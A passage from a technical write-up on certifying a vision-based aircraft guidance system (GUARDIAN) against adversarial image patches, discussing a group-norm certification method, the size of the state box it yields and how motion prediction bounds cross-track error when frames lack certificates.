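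Nakagawa and colleagues check all patch positions in one calculation instead of one by one. They divide the image into groups of pixels, measure the size of each group's change as the square root of its summed squared pixel changes, and limit the sum of these sizes. Every allowed patch satisfies this limit, wherever it is placed. This method took less than 3% of the time of their more exact formulation and verified 91% of the test samples on one network, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods.

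Their method certifies class labels by finding the largest possible difference between two outputs of the network. The same calculation could also find the largest and smallest cross-track estimates. A patch that crosses the border between groups counts as several changed groups, so the limit would have to allow for that. It is unclear whether the calculation could finish within 0.1 seconds.

The size of the box is a larger problem. If a patch in some position could make the estimate take almost any value, the box would reach both edges of the runway, and the second assumption would fail. A frame may also have no certificate, because the method of Zhou and colleagues returns only a label when the masked copies of an image suggest more than one patch.

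GUARDIAN builds each box from the current image alone, but the previous box and the equations of motion can also be used to predict a region where the aircraft must be. The true state must lie in the overlap between that region and the new box. If the images give no useful limit for a few frames, the filter could use the predicted region alone.

Suppose the last good box was ±0.5 m and ±1 degree, the aircraft carries out its commands exactly, and the disturbances stay within the limits of the runway test. After 3 seconds without a useful image, the box has grown to about ±1.05 m and ±2.7 degrees. In the earlier calculation, 3 seconds of steering by false estimates took the aircraft 9.4 m from the centerline. The difference arises because the filter ignores the uncertified estimates and accounts for the steering commands. But after 10 seconds the box would be about ±4.1 m and ±6.7 degrees,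 so a sticker that stays in view for that long would still leave little room to steer.
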